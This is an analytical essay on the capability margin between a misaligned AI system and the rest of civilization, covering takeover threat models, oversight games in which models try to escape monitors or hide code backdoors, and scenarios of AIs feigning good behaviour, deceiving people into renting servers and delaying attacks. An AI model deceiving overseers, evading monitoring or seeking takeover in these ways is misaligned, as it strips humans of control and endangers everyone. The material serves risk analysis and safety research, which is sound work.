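# The capability margin between a misaligned AI system and the rest of civilization

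## What the capability margin is and what it is measured against

A misaligned AI system is one with goals its makers did not intend. Its capability margin is the amount by which its ability to achieve those goals exceeds, or falls short of, everyone else's ability to stop it. The margin bears on whether such a system, once at work inside a company or out in the world, causes an incident that people notice and repair or a catastrophe that they cannot undo.

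*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey to which more than 100 experts contributed, names three conditions for people to lose control of AI: a system has the capabilities to undermine control, it has a propensity to use them for that, and people have placed it where it has the opportunity. A misaligned system in use already goes some way towards meeting the last two conditions. Whether it could succeed still depends on the opposition as much as on the system.

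### Basic terms

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system as aligned with its developers if it pursues the objectives they intend, and misaligned if it pursues others. In arguments about catastrophe, "misaligned" also means that the unintended goals conflict with human interests. Even then the term is broad, and Bengio and colleagues apply it to an early chatbot that unintentionally ended up sending a user threats of blackmail and hacking. Misalignment does not necessarily mean loss of control, because, as Uuk and colleagues point out, sufficient safety measures might hold a misaligned system in check.

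Deployment means putting an AI system to real use. The users may be the public or the staff of the company that built it, so a system can be deployed without anyone outside the company having heard of it.

A takeover occurs when AI systems gain control that humans cannot reverse. A scale by Stix and colleagues, which Uuk and colleagues summarise, helps to separate takeovers from lesser failures. It grades a loss of control by severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the consequences are to interrupt). A "deviation" is low on both. A "bounded" loss of control is severe, but people can end it. A "strict" one is severe and people cannot end it, which is where a takeover belongs. Relative strength affects persistence most directly, because how hard the consequences are to interrupt depends on who is trying to interrupt them.

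Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People disagree about whether it would last days or decades.

The last term, decisive strategic advantage, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a lead, in technology and in other respects, large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. According to Katja Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a project gets such an advantage when its capability is far enough ahead of other projects', and a faster takeoff widens the gap. The advantage is relative, so a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, as the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes. Whether a takeover needs a lead this large is a separate dispute.

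### Four parts of the margin

A system's side of the margin consists of its skill at each kind of task, the number of copies running, their speed, and their access to money, machines and people.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) defines a system as having advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done very well, confer significant power in today's world. Examples are scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Superhuman chess does not count because it doesn't confer that kind of power. Bengio and colleagues list other skills that bear on escaping control, including deception, evading oversight, and making working copies of oneself on new machines. Overseers would probably catch a system early if it were excellent at engineering but bad at deception.

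The number of copies can be very large, because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky assumes that the first AI able to do roughly any intellectual task a remote worker can do arrives around 2036. Based on a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the system could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, expects millions of copies on the computer clusters projected for about 2027. Both figures are forecasts, based on different dates and different hardware.

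Counting a system's copies overstates its capability. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call the count an inadequate measure of effective capability. Each copy needs computation, energy and permissions, useful work may depend on local information, and coordination among the copies may be unreliable. Copies of one model may also share its weaknesses, so a trick that defeats one could defeat them all. Copies also add to the margin only so far as they act as one party. Grace points out that all the instances of an AI program could together outproduce the rest of humanity and still have no decisive strategic advantage, because different owners would be directing them towards different ends.

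Amodei puts the speed of such a system at roughly 10 to 100 times the human rate of absorbing information and acting on it. Neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a modern chip runs at about two billion cycles a second, a hardware ratio that Carlsmith, following Bostrom, puts at ten million to one. But one chip cycle does much less than one thought, so Amodei's range is the more useful guide to how fast a system gets work done. Speed also matters much more in some contests than in others. In a break-in to a computer network, a hundredfold advantage could settle the matter before a person has read the first alert. In building a factory, it would improve the planning but would not make the concrete set faster. Amodei likewise notes that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may limit the system.

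Access is the part that developers and users control most directly, at least at the start. A model that knows how to make a bank transfer still can't make one without access to an account. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the channels through which a system can affect the world, such as an internet connection or cloud computing, from its permissions to run code, move money or open accounts. They also consider how critical the surrounding system is. A customer-service chatbot has fewer ways to affect the world than an agent with free access to a data centre.

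But a skilled AI system can gain access it was not given. Karnofsky imagines AI systems that earn money by trading and pay or deceive people into renting servers for them, so that they control machines the systems' original owners cannot switch off. Restrictions on access therefore work best against a system that is poor at persuasion and hacking.

### Individuals, institutions and other AI systems

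The margin is measured against the rest of civilization, meaning the humans, institutions and other AI systems that could use whatever resources they have to resist the misaligned system. The margin looks very different depending on which of them a comparison includes.

AI tests usually compare models with individual humans, since it is easy to give a person and a model the same exam. This is the least informative comparison for judging whether an AI could take over. Carlsmith observes that the most powerful human actors have been groups equipped with technology, such as countries and corporations, and that a single human without tools or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. An AI that beats the best living expert at a task would need to be more capable still to beat the expert's employer, and even more capable to beat a government that can call on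 every employer in the country.

Institutions have powers that tests of skill don't measure. A state can cut the electricity to a data centre, freeze bank accounts and send soldiers. Large organisations are also good at any job that many people can do in parallel. But according to Carlsmith, human abilities still limit them. An agency of ten thousand people does not think a hundred times faster than one of its members, and on many questions it thinks more slowly. Amodei measures AI against institutions when he asks what a national security adviser should make of a new country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, that can take ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries take.

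Bostrom measures an AI system's capability against that of other AI systems. *Superintelligence* compares the leading AI project with its rivals, and *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book, restates its core claim as one about a system's intelligence relative to other intelligent systems. Rival AI systems can shrink the margin quickly because, unlike humans, they are also fast and easy to copy. They count towards the rest of civilization only if they resist the misaligned system; if they side with it, their capabilities count towards its own.

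A hypothetical case shows how much the three can differ. Take an AI system that finds flaws in software and uses them to break into networks, running as a few thousand copies on rented servers. It is far ahead of the lone administrator of a company network, because it can read all of the company's code in the time the administrator takes to read one file. But a state that has found out about the system is well ahead of it, since officials can order the hosting company to switch the servers off. If defenders use another developer's model of the same generation to find and repair the same flaws, the system and the defenders are about level, and the outcome may depend on who started first. Calling the system "more capable than humans" would be correct in the first comparison but wrong in the second, even though the system itself is the same in both.

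### Why one number misleads

Some writers compress all this into a subtraction. Sienicki and Sienicki define a "capability–control gap" at time *t*:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI means the AI's capabilities that could have serious consequences in a given deployment. C_control means the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt the AI. The capability margin is slightly broader because it also counts resistance from people and rival AI systems with no assigned role in controlling the AI.

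The formula has one clear use, which is to show that the gap widens whenever C_AI grows faster than C_control, whatever its starting size. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that a widening gap may still leave ample protection for some time, and that a constant gap may have been unsafe from the beginning. Neither quantity has an agreed scale. Rescaling two unrelated indices to run from 0 to 1 does not make them comparable, and the choice of weights would change the size of the gap and even its apparent rate of growth. Sienicki and Sienicki treat the equation as shorthand for a relationship and put no numbers into it.

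The more basic problem is that AI abilities are uneven. Bengio and colleagues call them "jagged" and conclude that a single metric can hardly capture them. For example, in July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, at a time when a pop-up advertisement on a website could derail an AI agent's entire task.

Averaging across fields can hide the gap that matters. Suppose we rate a system and its opponents from 0 to 10 in three fields. The system scores 9 against the defenders' 5 in breaking into computers, 3 against 6 in persuasion, and 3 against 7 in running factories and supply lines. The system averages 5 and the defenders 6, so the overall gap is −1 and civilization looks safe. But the gap that matters is +4 if breaking into computers would give the system everything it needs, and −4 if its plan also requires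 factories. The same average could therefore describe a serious danger or a hopeless attempt. If the defenders then raise their persuasion score from 6 to 9, the overall gap improves to −2, but they are still just as vulnerable to break-ins. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that an aggregate score can hide inadequate protection in one critical channel behind improvements elsewhere, and they recommend separate requirements for separate kinds of failure.

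Comparison is still possible. *Don't Fear the Reaper* criticizes Bostrom for never defining intelligence in a way that could be quantified, and the criticism is fair against any argument that needs a precise quantity. For other arguments, Carlsmith has a good reply. He points out that which of two houses is better to live in also depends on many things, yet a mansion can still be preferable to a shack. A side that leads in every field that matters is ahead however those fields are weighted, so the weights matter only when each side leads in some of them.

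### The margin moves after deployment

A developer who assesses a system before deployment measures the margin at that time, but each part of the margin may have changed by the time a misaligned system acts. Skill can rise without retraining. The performance of reasoning models depends partly on how much computing power they use while answering, and Bengio and colleagues note that their effective capabilities can therefore improve after development as users allocate more. The number of copies grows with commercial demand. Access tends to widen as users come to trust a product and connect it to more of their accounts and tools.

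Karnofsky describes a scenario in which AI systems deliberately delay an attack until it has a real chance of succeeding, much as a rebellious population avoids isolated and doomed uprisings. Until then the systems mostly behave well, so companies deploy more of them in more important roles. In that scenario, a reassuring assessment on the first day is accurate but irrelevant to the later risk.

Waiting is also risky for the system, because defenders can use the time to discover the misalignment, tighten permissions or bring in a better model. Sienicki and Sienicki compare the time between consequential changes to a deployed system with the time people need to assess a change and respond. If changes come faster than responses, safeguards may fall behind, although existing restrictions sometimes cover a change and a developer can always hold a deployment back. A model that is harmless in one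 decade could also be dangerous in the next because of what people have connected to such models in the meantime. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a "state of vulnerability" that society as a whole may reach, after which every further deployment risks a loss of control unless someone can guarantee that nothing will ever trigger one.

The margin also depends on which model is measured. A company may release one model to the public while its own staff use a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders neither use nor understand such internally deployed systems. Estimates based on public models will then understate the skill of the best system in use, and outside defenders will only be able to buy weaker AI tools. But the released model may have more access, since it can reach millions of customers and their accounts. The internal model may work under tighter restrictions,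 though perhaps with access to the code and computers that produce the next model. Which of the two has the larger margin depends on how well the company guards those computers.

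## How the chance of a takeover depends on the size of the gap

A developer who deploys a misaligned system does not know its exact capability margin, so any estimate of the danger has to cover a range of possible margins. One way to do this is to split the range into bands. The estimator judges how likely each band is and how likely catastrophe would be within it, then adds up the products:

P(catastrophe, given a misaligned deployment) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

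Each weight w is the probability that the margin is in that band, and the weights sum to 1. Each p is the chance of catastrophe if the margin is in that band.

The formula covers only part of the overall risk. Carlsmith breaks the case for an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each conditional on the ones before, and the margin matters most in the fifth. That premise is that AI systems already seeking power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage will go on to permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5% in 2021 and above 10% a year later. Those figures allow for the possibility that nobody builds or deploys such systems, so they are not comparable with the percentages below, which assume that a misaligned system is already in use.

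### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from data.

| Margin of the system | Weight | Chance of catastrophe | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker than the rest of civilization | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| Comparable | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Far stronger | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.1206, or about 12% |

The top band has a tenth of the weight but accounts for three quarters of the total, because catastrophe is 900 times as likely there as in the bottom band. Moving 0.1 of weight from the bottom band to the top raises the total from 12.1% to about 21%. Making weak systems ten times as dangerous, at 0.01 instead of 0.001, raises it only to 12.6%. Two people can therefore agree that a system is probably too weak to do much harm and still disagree widely about the risk, if one gives the top band 2% and the other gives it 20%.

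Estimating the risk from the most likely margin alone is also a mistake. In the example, the most likely margin is "weaker", where the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, less than a hundredth of the correct total.

### Steep and gradual curves

With more bands, the chances trace out a curve that rises with the margin. Economists call a curve of this kind a contest success function and use it for lawsuits, elections and wars. In the version most of them used, which Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, took as a starting point, a side's chance of winning depends on the ratio of the two sides' resources, C₁ and C₂:

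p₁ = C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)

The exponent m sets how steep the curve is. A side with 10% more resources than its opponent wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 72% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the curve approaches a step, where the side with even slightly more resources always wins.

Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which the difference between the two sides matters instead of the ratio:

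p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp[k(C₂ − C₁)])

This S-shaped curve is steepest where the sides are equal, and k has the same role as m. A side that commits nothing has no chance of winning under the ratio formula, but some chance under this one. Hirshleifer expected the ratio formula to suit battles on open ground with full information, and the difference formula to suit conflicts with refuges, poor information and victors who tire. A struggle with an AI system that can hide copies of itself seems closer to the second kind. But Sung-Ha Hwang, in a Santa Fe Institute paper, found no consensus on which formula fits real conflicts better.

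If the curve for takeover is close to a step, the weighted sum is roughly the probability that the margin exceeds the threshold. Someone who is 80% sure that a system falls short of the threshold should then put the risk at about 20%. People could learn little about where the threshold lies from the safety record of weaker systems, since all of those systems would fail, and one modest upgrade could turn near-certain failure into near-certain success. With a gradual curve, weak systems would sometimes get part of the way, and people could estimate the danger from how often that happened. Each improvement in defence would lower the risk a little, though no realistic lead would make the defenders completely safe. Whether the real curve is steep is a separate dispute.

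Wars provide some evidence that the curve is gradual. Arreguin-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars*, examined 200 wars from 1800 to 2003 in which one side had at least five times the other's material power, measured by population and armed forces. The stronger side won 71.5% of them, though its win rate fell from 88.2% in 1800–49 to 48.8% in 1950–99. Putting a five-to-one advantage and a 71.5% success rate into the ratio formula gives an m of about 0.6, which makes the curve very gradual. The true m would be lower because many of the stronger sides had more than a five-to-one advantage.

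However, Arreguin-Toft attributes the results more to how the two sides' strategies interact than to their starting power, and population and troop numbers leave out most of what would make an AI system dangerous. The weak side also often wins such a war by making the strong side give up and withdraw. This strategy could help humans resist a stronger AI system if the system had somewhere to withdraw to. It would be little help to a weak AI system attempting a takeover, because outlasting an opponent does not bring control of the opponent's country.

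### Many deployments

Companies deploy AI systems repeatedly, so a small chance of catastrophe per deployment can become a large chance overall. If the chance is 0.1% each time and the deployments are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 deployments is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. In 1,000 deployments, it is about 63%.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same arithmetic as a half-life, the time it takes for the chance of still having control to fall to one half. At a risk of 0.1% per event, the half-life is 693 events, which is about 13 years if the events come weekly and less than two years if they come daily. Halving the frequency of risky events therefore lengthens the half-life about as much as halving the risk of each one.

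But the risks from separate deployments are probably not independent, because copies of one model share its goals and weaknesses and face much the same defenders. Suppose the 0.1% is the chance that this model can defeat every safeguard anywhere. Then 100 deployments carry the same 0.1% risk as one, because either all of them are dangerous or none is.

In the three-band example, treating ten deployments as independent, each with the 12% risk, gives a 72% chance of at least one catastrophe. If all ten instead fall in the same unknown band, and only luck within the band varies, the chance is about 30%. The risk also shifts toward the comparable band, which now accounts for nearly two thirds of it, because a system there that fails once may succeed on a later try. Extra deployments add little risk in the far-stronger band, because such a system would probably have won the first time.

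Defenders who catch a failed attempt can also repair the flaw it used, which lowers the risk from later attempts. But the next model may be more capable, in which case a long run of safe deployments is weaker evidence that the next deployment will be safe.

### Elo ratings

To draw a curve from evidence, researchers need a scale for skill and a large number of contests. The Elo system, devised for chess, provides the scale. It gives each player a rating and predicts the weaker player's expected score from the gap D between the two ratings:

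expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

The expected score is the probability of winning, with a draw counting as half a win. A gap of 100 points gives the weaker side an expected score of 36%, 200 points gives 24%, 400 points gives 1/11, or about 9%, and 800 points gives 1%. Every 400 points multiplies the odds against the weaker side by ten. The predictions depend only on the gaps, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged.

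The Elo formula is Hirshleifer's difference curve with k set to about 0.0058. Because k is fixed, every Elo curve looks equally gradual, even for contests in which a small improvement in ability lets a player win almost every game. In those contests, the improvement raises the player's rating by hundreds of points, because ratings are calculated from results. Anyone applying Elo to AI therefore has to measure how steeply ratings rise with ability in each kind of contest.

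### How well weaker models oversee stronger ones

Engels and colleagues made that measurement for AI oversight. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" oversees and a "Houdini" tries to defeat the oversight. For each game, they fitted two ratings to each model's win rates, one for each role. For general skill, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

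They expected skill at a game to depend on general skill in three stages. Below some minimum, g₁, a player is hopeless and small gains do not help, as with a toddler at chess. Above g₁ the game rating rises in a straight line with slope α. Beyond a second point, g₂, the player has mastered the game and extra intelligence adds nothing, as with noughts and crosses:

E(g) = E₁ if g ≤ g₁
E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g₁ < g < g₂
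E(g) = E₂ if g ≥ g₂

If α is 2, a 100-point lead in general skill becomes a 200-point lead in the game, and the weaker side's expected score drops from 36% to 24%. The upper plateau also matters for takeover, because a much more intelligent system would gain no further advantage at any task where performance has already levelled off. Engels and colleagues first tried the model on a simple counting game with a known perfect strategy, where the ratings showed all three stages. For the four oversight games, they used a statistical test to choose between this curve and simpler ones.

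| Game | What happens | Effect of more general skill | Oversight success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five honest players try to identify one hidden traitor | Both roles improve, detection faster than deception | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides between two debaters defending opposite answers | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A model hides a flaw in a program and an inspector looks for it | Attackers improve faster than inspectors | 10.0% |
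| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping its company, with a narrator deciding events | Monitors improve, escapers stay roughly level | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a study of deception in negotiations between mismatched models, summarises the results as success falling below 52%. That is correct, but it suggests that oversight works about half the time, when in three of the games it failed about nine times in ten.

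The Wargames figure is close to the 9% that Elo predicts for a 400-point gap, but for a different reason. The gap is measured in points for general capability, not for skill at the game, and stronger escapers did hardly better than weak ones. Most of the overseer's difficulty in Wargames must therefore come from rules that favour the escaper, and it would remain if the gap were smaller.

All four percentages describe the best available chain of overseers, a scheme that Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model that checks the next, and every step has to succeed. Splitting oversight into steps can help or hurt. Suppose the gap is 400 points and α is 1 for both roles. If neither role has a built-in advantage, direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time, while two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of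 the time each, or 6% together. If overseers have a built-in advantage of 400 points, direct oversight succeeds 50% of the time, while two steps succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together. Chains therefore help most where the contest already favours the overseer.

The percentages are also an extrapolation. The 14 models spanned only 274 Arena points, from 1103 to 1377, and the calculation assumes that the fitted lines continue beyond that range without a plateau. The researchers ran most of the games between February and April 2025, with models far weaker than those of late 2026. They also told the models to deceive, and a model with its own reasons to deceive may behave differently. Many of the hidden flaws in Backdoor Code were obvious to humans. Wargames is weak evidence about a real escape because it is a storytelling contest, and the narrator brought the same fictional scientist,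 a character from a chatbot site, into 12% of the transcripts.

### Tests since 2025

Engels and colleagues found that stronger attackers in Backdoor Code were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, but no better at hiding a working one. This may not hold generally. In *FormalJudge* (2026), language-model judges became less accurate as the agents they judged grew larger, because larger agents produced more convincing fake files and more coherent invented reasoning. The study used four models of one family, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, as both agents and judges, in all 16 pairings. Each judge had to tell 200 deceptive records of an agent's work from 200 honest ones. Having the judge reason step by step did not consistently help. *FormalJudge* reports a fundamental asymmetry between such judges and formal checks, so how steeply oversight worsens as the gap grows may depend on the method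 of oversight as much as on the overseer's skill.

*SocialGym* (2026) gives reason to doubt that a single rating can measure general strength. It rated ten models on 18 competitive games, then recalculated the ratings for each type of game. Hidden-role games alone reproduced the overall ranking. But in simple textbook games from game theory, the small model Gemma3-4B came second, while the larger Gemma3-12B came last, 166 points behind it. By the Elo formula, the larger model would score only about 28% against the smaller one. In two economic games the smallest model came second, although most of the differences there were too small to separate the players. If rankings can change this much between types of game, a ranking from games is a poor guide to skill at hacking or diplomacy.

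### Trading quality for numbers

Elo treats each side as a single player. An AI system would more likely be many copies facing many people, so it also matters how far better fighters can make up for smaller numbers. During the First World War the engineer Frederick Lanchester and the Russian officer M. Osipov worked this out independently for armies. If A soldiers with firepower α each face B soldiers with firepower β each, and everybody can aim at anybody, the losses follow two equations:

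dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

The quantity αA² − βB² then stays constant through the battle, and the side with the larger term wins. This rule is called the square law because it squares the number of soldiers, but not their quality. An army outnumbered ten to one therefore needs 100 times the firepower per soldier to match its opponent. If the soldiers can only fight one against one, as with spears in a narrow pass, a linear law applies and ten times is enough.

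Applied to AI, the square law gives an advantage to whichever side can add fighters most easily. The hundredfold speed at the top of Amodei's range would offset only a tenfold shortage of numbers, whereas doubling the number of copies would be worth as much as making each copy four times as effective. An attacker also does better under this law by fighting its opponents one group at a time. For example, 1,000 soldiers would lose to 1,400 equally good ones who fought together. But if the 1,400 came in two groups of 700, the 1,000 would beat the first group with about 714 left, then beat the second with about 141 left. The size of the rest of civilization therefore protects it only to the extent that its parts act together.

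Lanchester's laws leave out luck, and Hirshleifer notes that they are the extreme case in which the contest curve becomes a step. They also assume that losses build up gradually. This assumption fits artillery better than hacking, where one unknown flaw can give an attacker access to thousands of computers at once and the side that moves first may never face a counterattack.

### The conquistadors as precedents

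In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published by AI Impacts, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses three conquests to argue that an AI system could take over without becoming stronger than the rest of the world combined, as some people think it would have to. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and two years later took the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and seized its emperor at a meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, captured a string of strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, against opponents who sometimes had more cannons.

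Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can conquer a large region even if it has a tiny share of the region's resources, knows little about the region and quarrels internally. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish army sent to arrest him. The conquerors also didn't need overwhelming technology. Kokotajlo thinks they were somewhat better equipped, somewhat more cunning and more experienced in conquest than the people they fought.

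In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes the mechanism as mostly diplomatic. A conqueror persuades people to obey by seeming a better choice than rival rulers, and each victory brings allies for the next battle. An AI system could begin the same way, by advising one human faction against another. On this model, the resources a system has at the start are a poor measure of its margin, because a system that recruits well can end up with most of its opponents' resources.

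Historians dispute what the cases show. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall rejects the story that a few outnumbered Spaniards rapidly brought down great empires. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, native allies vastly outnumbered the Spaniards, and the conquest was in many respects a civil war between natives. Kokotajlo's own figures are consistent with this. The sides were not far from even in the deciding battle, the final assault on the Aztec capital, where Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native allies against perhaps 80,000 to 300,000 defenders.

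Cortés's reliance on local allies fits Kokotajlo's argument, in which recruiting allies is how a small advantage leads to a takeover. But the allies had strong reasons of their own to fight the Aztecs, and without those grievances Cortés's 500 men would probably have died on the way. His conquest is therefore evidence that an outsider can exploit a divided society, which is a narrower claim than saying a small edge in technology and cunning is enough to take over.

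The other main objection, made by Matthew Barnett in a reply to the AI Impacts post, is that smallpox and other Old World diseases were the main reason the Aztecs and Incas fell. They killed much of the population, a successor to the Inca throne and much of the Aztec chain of command. Barnett adds that until the late nineteenth century Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity, although many African states had technology no better than the Aztecs'. Kokotajlo at first limited his claim to times of "chaos & disruption", then dropped that limit after reading three history books.

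Kokotajlo's best reply is that plague played no part in Afonso's success. But Afonso's aims were much smaller, since he sought to hold ports rather than rule the empires behind them. Sharman (2019), in *Empires of the Weak*, argues that Europeans had no general military superiority in this period and that they expanded partly by deferring to strong Asian and African states. *Myths of military revolution* adds that the new European ways of war were absent from the overseas expeditions. Both points weaken the case for technology as the explanation, but they are consistent with Kokotajlo's emphasis on local allies. Philip Hoffman, in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, doubts that either disease or gunpowder is a complete explanation. Historians disagree so much about the causes that nobody can infer from these cases how large an advantage the conquerors had, let alone how large an AI system's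 would need to be.

Three successes also don't give a success rate without a count of the failures. When asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties wandered the Americas, found little and starved, and that Cortés and Pizarro nearly did too. The post does have a fair answer to the objection that it picked only successes, which is that the Aztecs and Incas were the two largest empires in the Americas and both fell.

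### From games and conquests to a whole civilization

In a game, the overseer has one task and the result is final. Real defenders have several layers of protection, so a missed deception need not be fatal, and they can change the rules partway through. But the system has the advantage when it can choose where and when to act. A game rating averages performance over many problems and rounds, whereas an attacker with a choice would look for the problem that defenders handle worst. Ratings also require repeated play, so nobody can fit one to an event that would happen at most once.

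The conquest cases also leave out what an AI system depends on. Cortés's men could live off local food and recruit wherever they went. An AI system needs electricity, chips and people to maintain its machines, and its opponents control most of these at the start. Those opponents may also have equally good models to put to work, whereas the Aztecs had no equivalent. In other ways an AI system would be better placed than Cortés, because it can copy itself and companies have already connected it to their accounts and networks.

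A takeover would also require control of the whole world, which no empire has ever achieved. The fall of Mexico left the Incas, the Ottomans and China untouched, and Pizarro's successors did not complete their conquest of Peru until 1572. Kokotajlo argues that empires become harder to hold together as they grow because of distance, language and weakening loyalty. These problems would limit an AI system less if its copies shared one set of goals and could exchange messages across the planet in a fraction of a second. It would still need obedient people or working robots in nearly every country at once to run the physical world.

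## How large an advantage a takeover would need

Estimates of how large an advantage a takeover would need come mostly from argument, because history doesn't settle the question. Some writers think a single AI system would have to be far cleverer than any human, while others think enough copies of a system with ordinary skill would be sufficient. An objection that seriously weakens one of these arguments often doesn't affect another.

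### One system with superior skill

*Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 reading-group post, summarises Bostrom's four-phase route to a decisive strategic advantage. First, researchers build a "seed" AI that gradually gets better at improving itself. The AI then takes over most of that work, and its abilities rise very fast. Next it prepares in secret, making a long-term plan, acting friendly and escaping human control if it has to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing its human opponents.

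Bostrom names six "superpowers" that would help an AI take over: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and earning money. The AI could start with one and use it to build the others. A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capability of the rest of civilization. An AI with a superpower in strategy would therefore win most contests almost by definition, and the hard part of the argument is explaining how any system could get that far ahead.

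Bostrom argues that a small lead could be enough if progress accelerates during takeoff, because a project that starts slightly behind could still have a weak system when the leader's becomes superintelligent. Leading technology projects have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next project, according to Grace's summary of his chapter on the subject, and a lead of that size is rarely enough to dominate anyone without such acceleration. The argument also assumes that nobody copies or confiscates the leader's work in the meantime.

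The AI researcher Paul Christiano quantified the jump in a reply that Grace published alongside the summary. New technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them alone, because selling a technology widely earns more than hoarding it. Christiano estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The team would then be worth $10 trillion a year, which Christiano called a modest fraction of world output.

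The budget in that estimate is now out of date. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. A 200-fold rise from $50 billion would reach $10 trillion. This is still an enormous jump, and the world economy has grown too, but Christiano's objection is much weaker against a company of that size than against the small team he had in mind.

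A reader of the post objected that a project would not have to match the whole economy, because it could steal, and because controlling a well-chosen part, such as the armed forces, might be enough. Christiano answered that a firm that rich would be more likely to have its assets seized than to get away with robbing everyone else, unless its capabilities jumped before others were ready. So the two sides disagree mostly about whether a project could take others by surprise, and less about how large its advantage would need to be.

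The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes Bostrom's assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. He argues that animal brains grew for a long time before humans appeared without bringing such a gain, and suggests that a superintelligence might stand to a human as an elephant stands to a mouse. The best reply is that elephants can't plan against mice, whereas the AI in Bostrom's scenario can plan against people. That reply works, but it implies that planning is the important skill and that "intelligence" is a loose name for it.

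Bostrom also describes a much lower threshold for an agent that is patient, careful about risks and unopposed. Such an agent could eventually take over much of the reachable universe with abilities no greater than humanity's present ones. Nearly all of the advantage a takeover needs is therefore for overcoming opposition.

### Methods that nobody foresees

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, consider an AI that is better than every human at almost every mental task. They compare humanity facing such an AI to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The cavalry's officers could not have listed the weapons that would kill them. Similarly, defenders who have blocked every attack they can think of have not shown that they are safe. The premise is that decisive technologies or tactics remain undiscovered and that the AI could find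 and build them before anyone stopped it.

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that strong superiority in one or two respects may be enough for a takeover. They emphasize speed most. They calculate that a machine whose hardware is ten million times as fast as neurons would think 10,000 times as fast as a person, even if it needed 1,000 transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural signal.

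That figure is a physical limit, and current models are nowhere near it. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that people think at roughly 380 words a minute, or about eight tokens a second (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). A typical chatbot writes a few times faster than that.

Fast thinking also doesn't make experiments finish sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares raise this problem themselves in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, using a three-hour shopping trip of which two hours go on travel by horse. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes 72 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times as fast. In general, if thinking takes up a share f of a project and becomes s times as fast, then

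overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If thinking is 90% of the work, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only ten times as fast.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that f can change, because a good enough thinker can redesign the work. It can simulate instead of testing, run many quick tests in parallel, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. They point to the Human Genome Project, which researchers expected to take 15 years and which finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Stronger evidence than that modest time saving is that researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, after methods and equipment had improved. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the need for data may slow an AI down, but they think it would do so by much less than most people expect. The difference surely varies by field, because software can be tested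 in seconds, while researchers studying a disease in living animals have to wait for the animals to fall ill.

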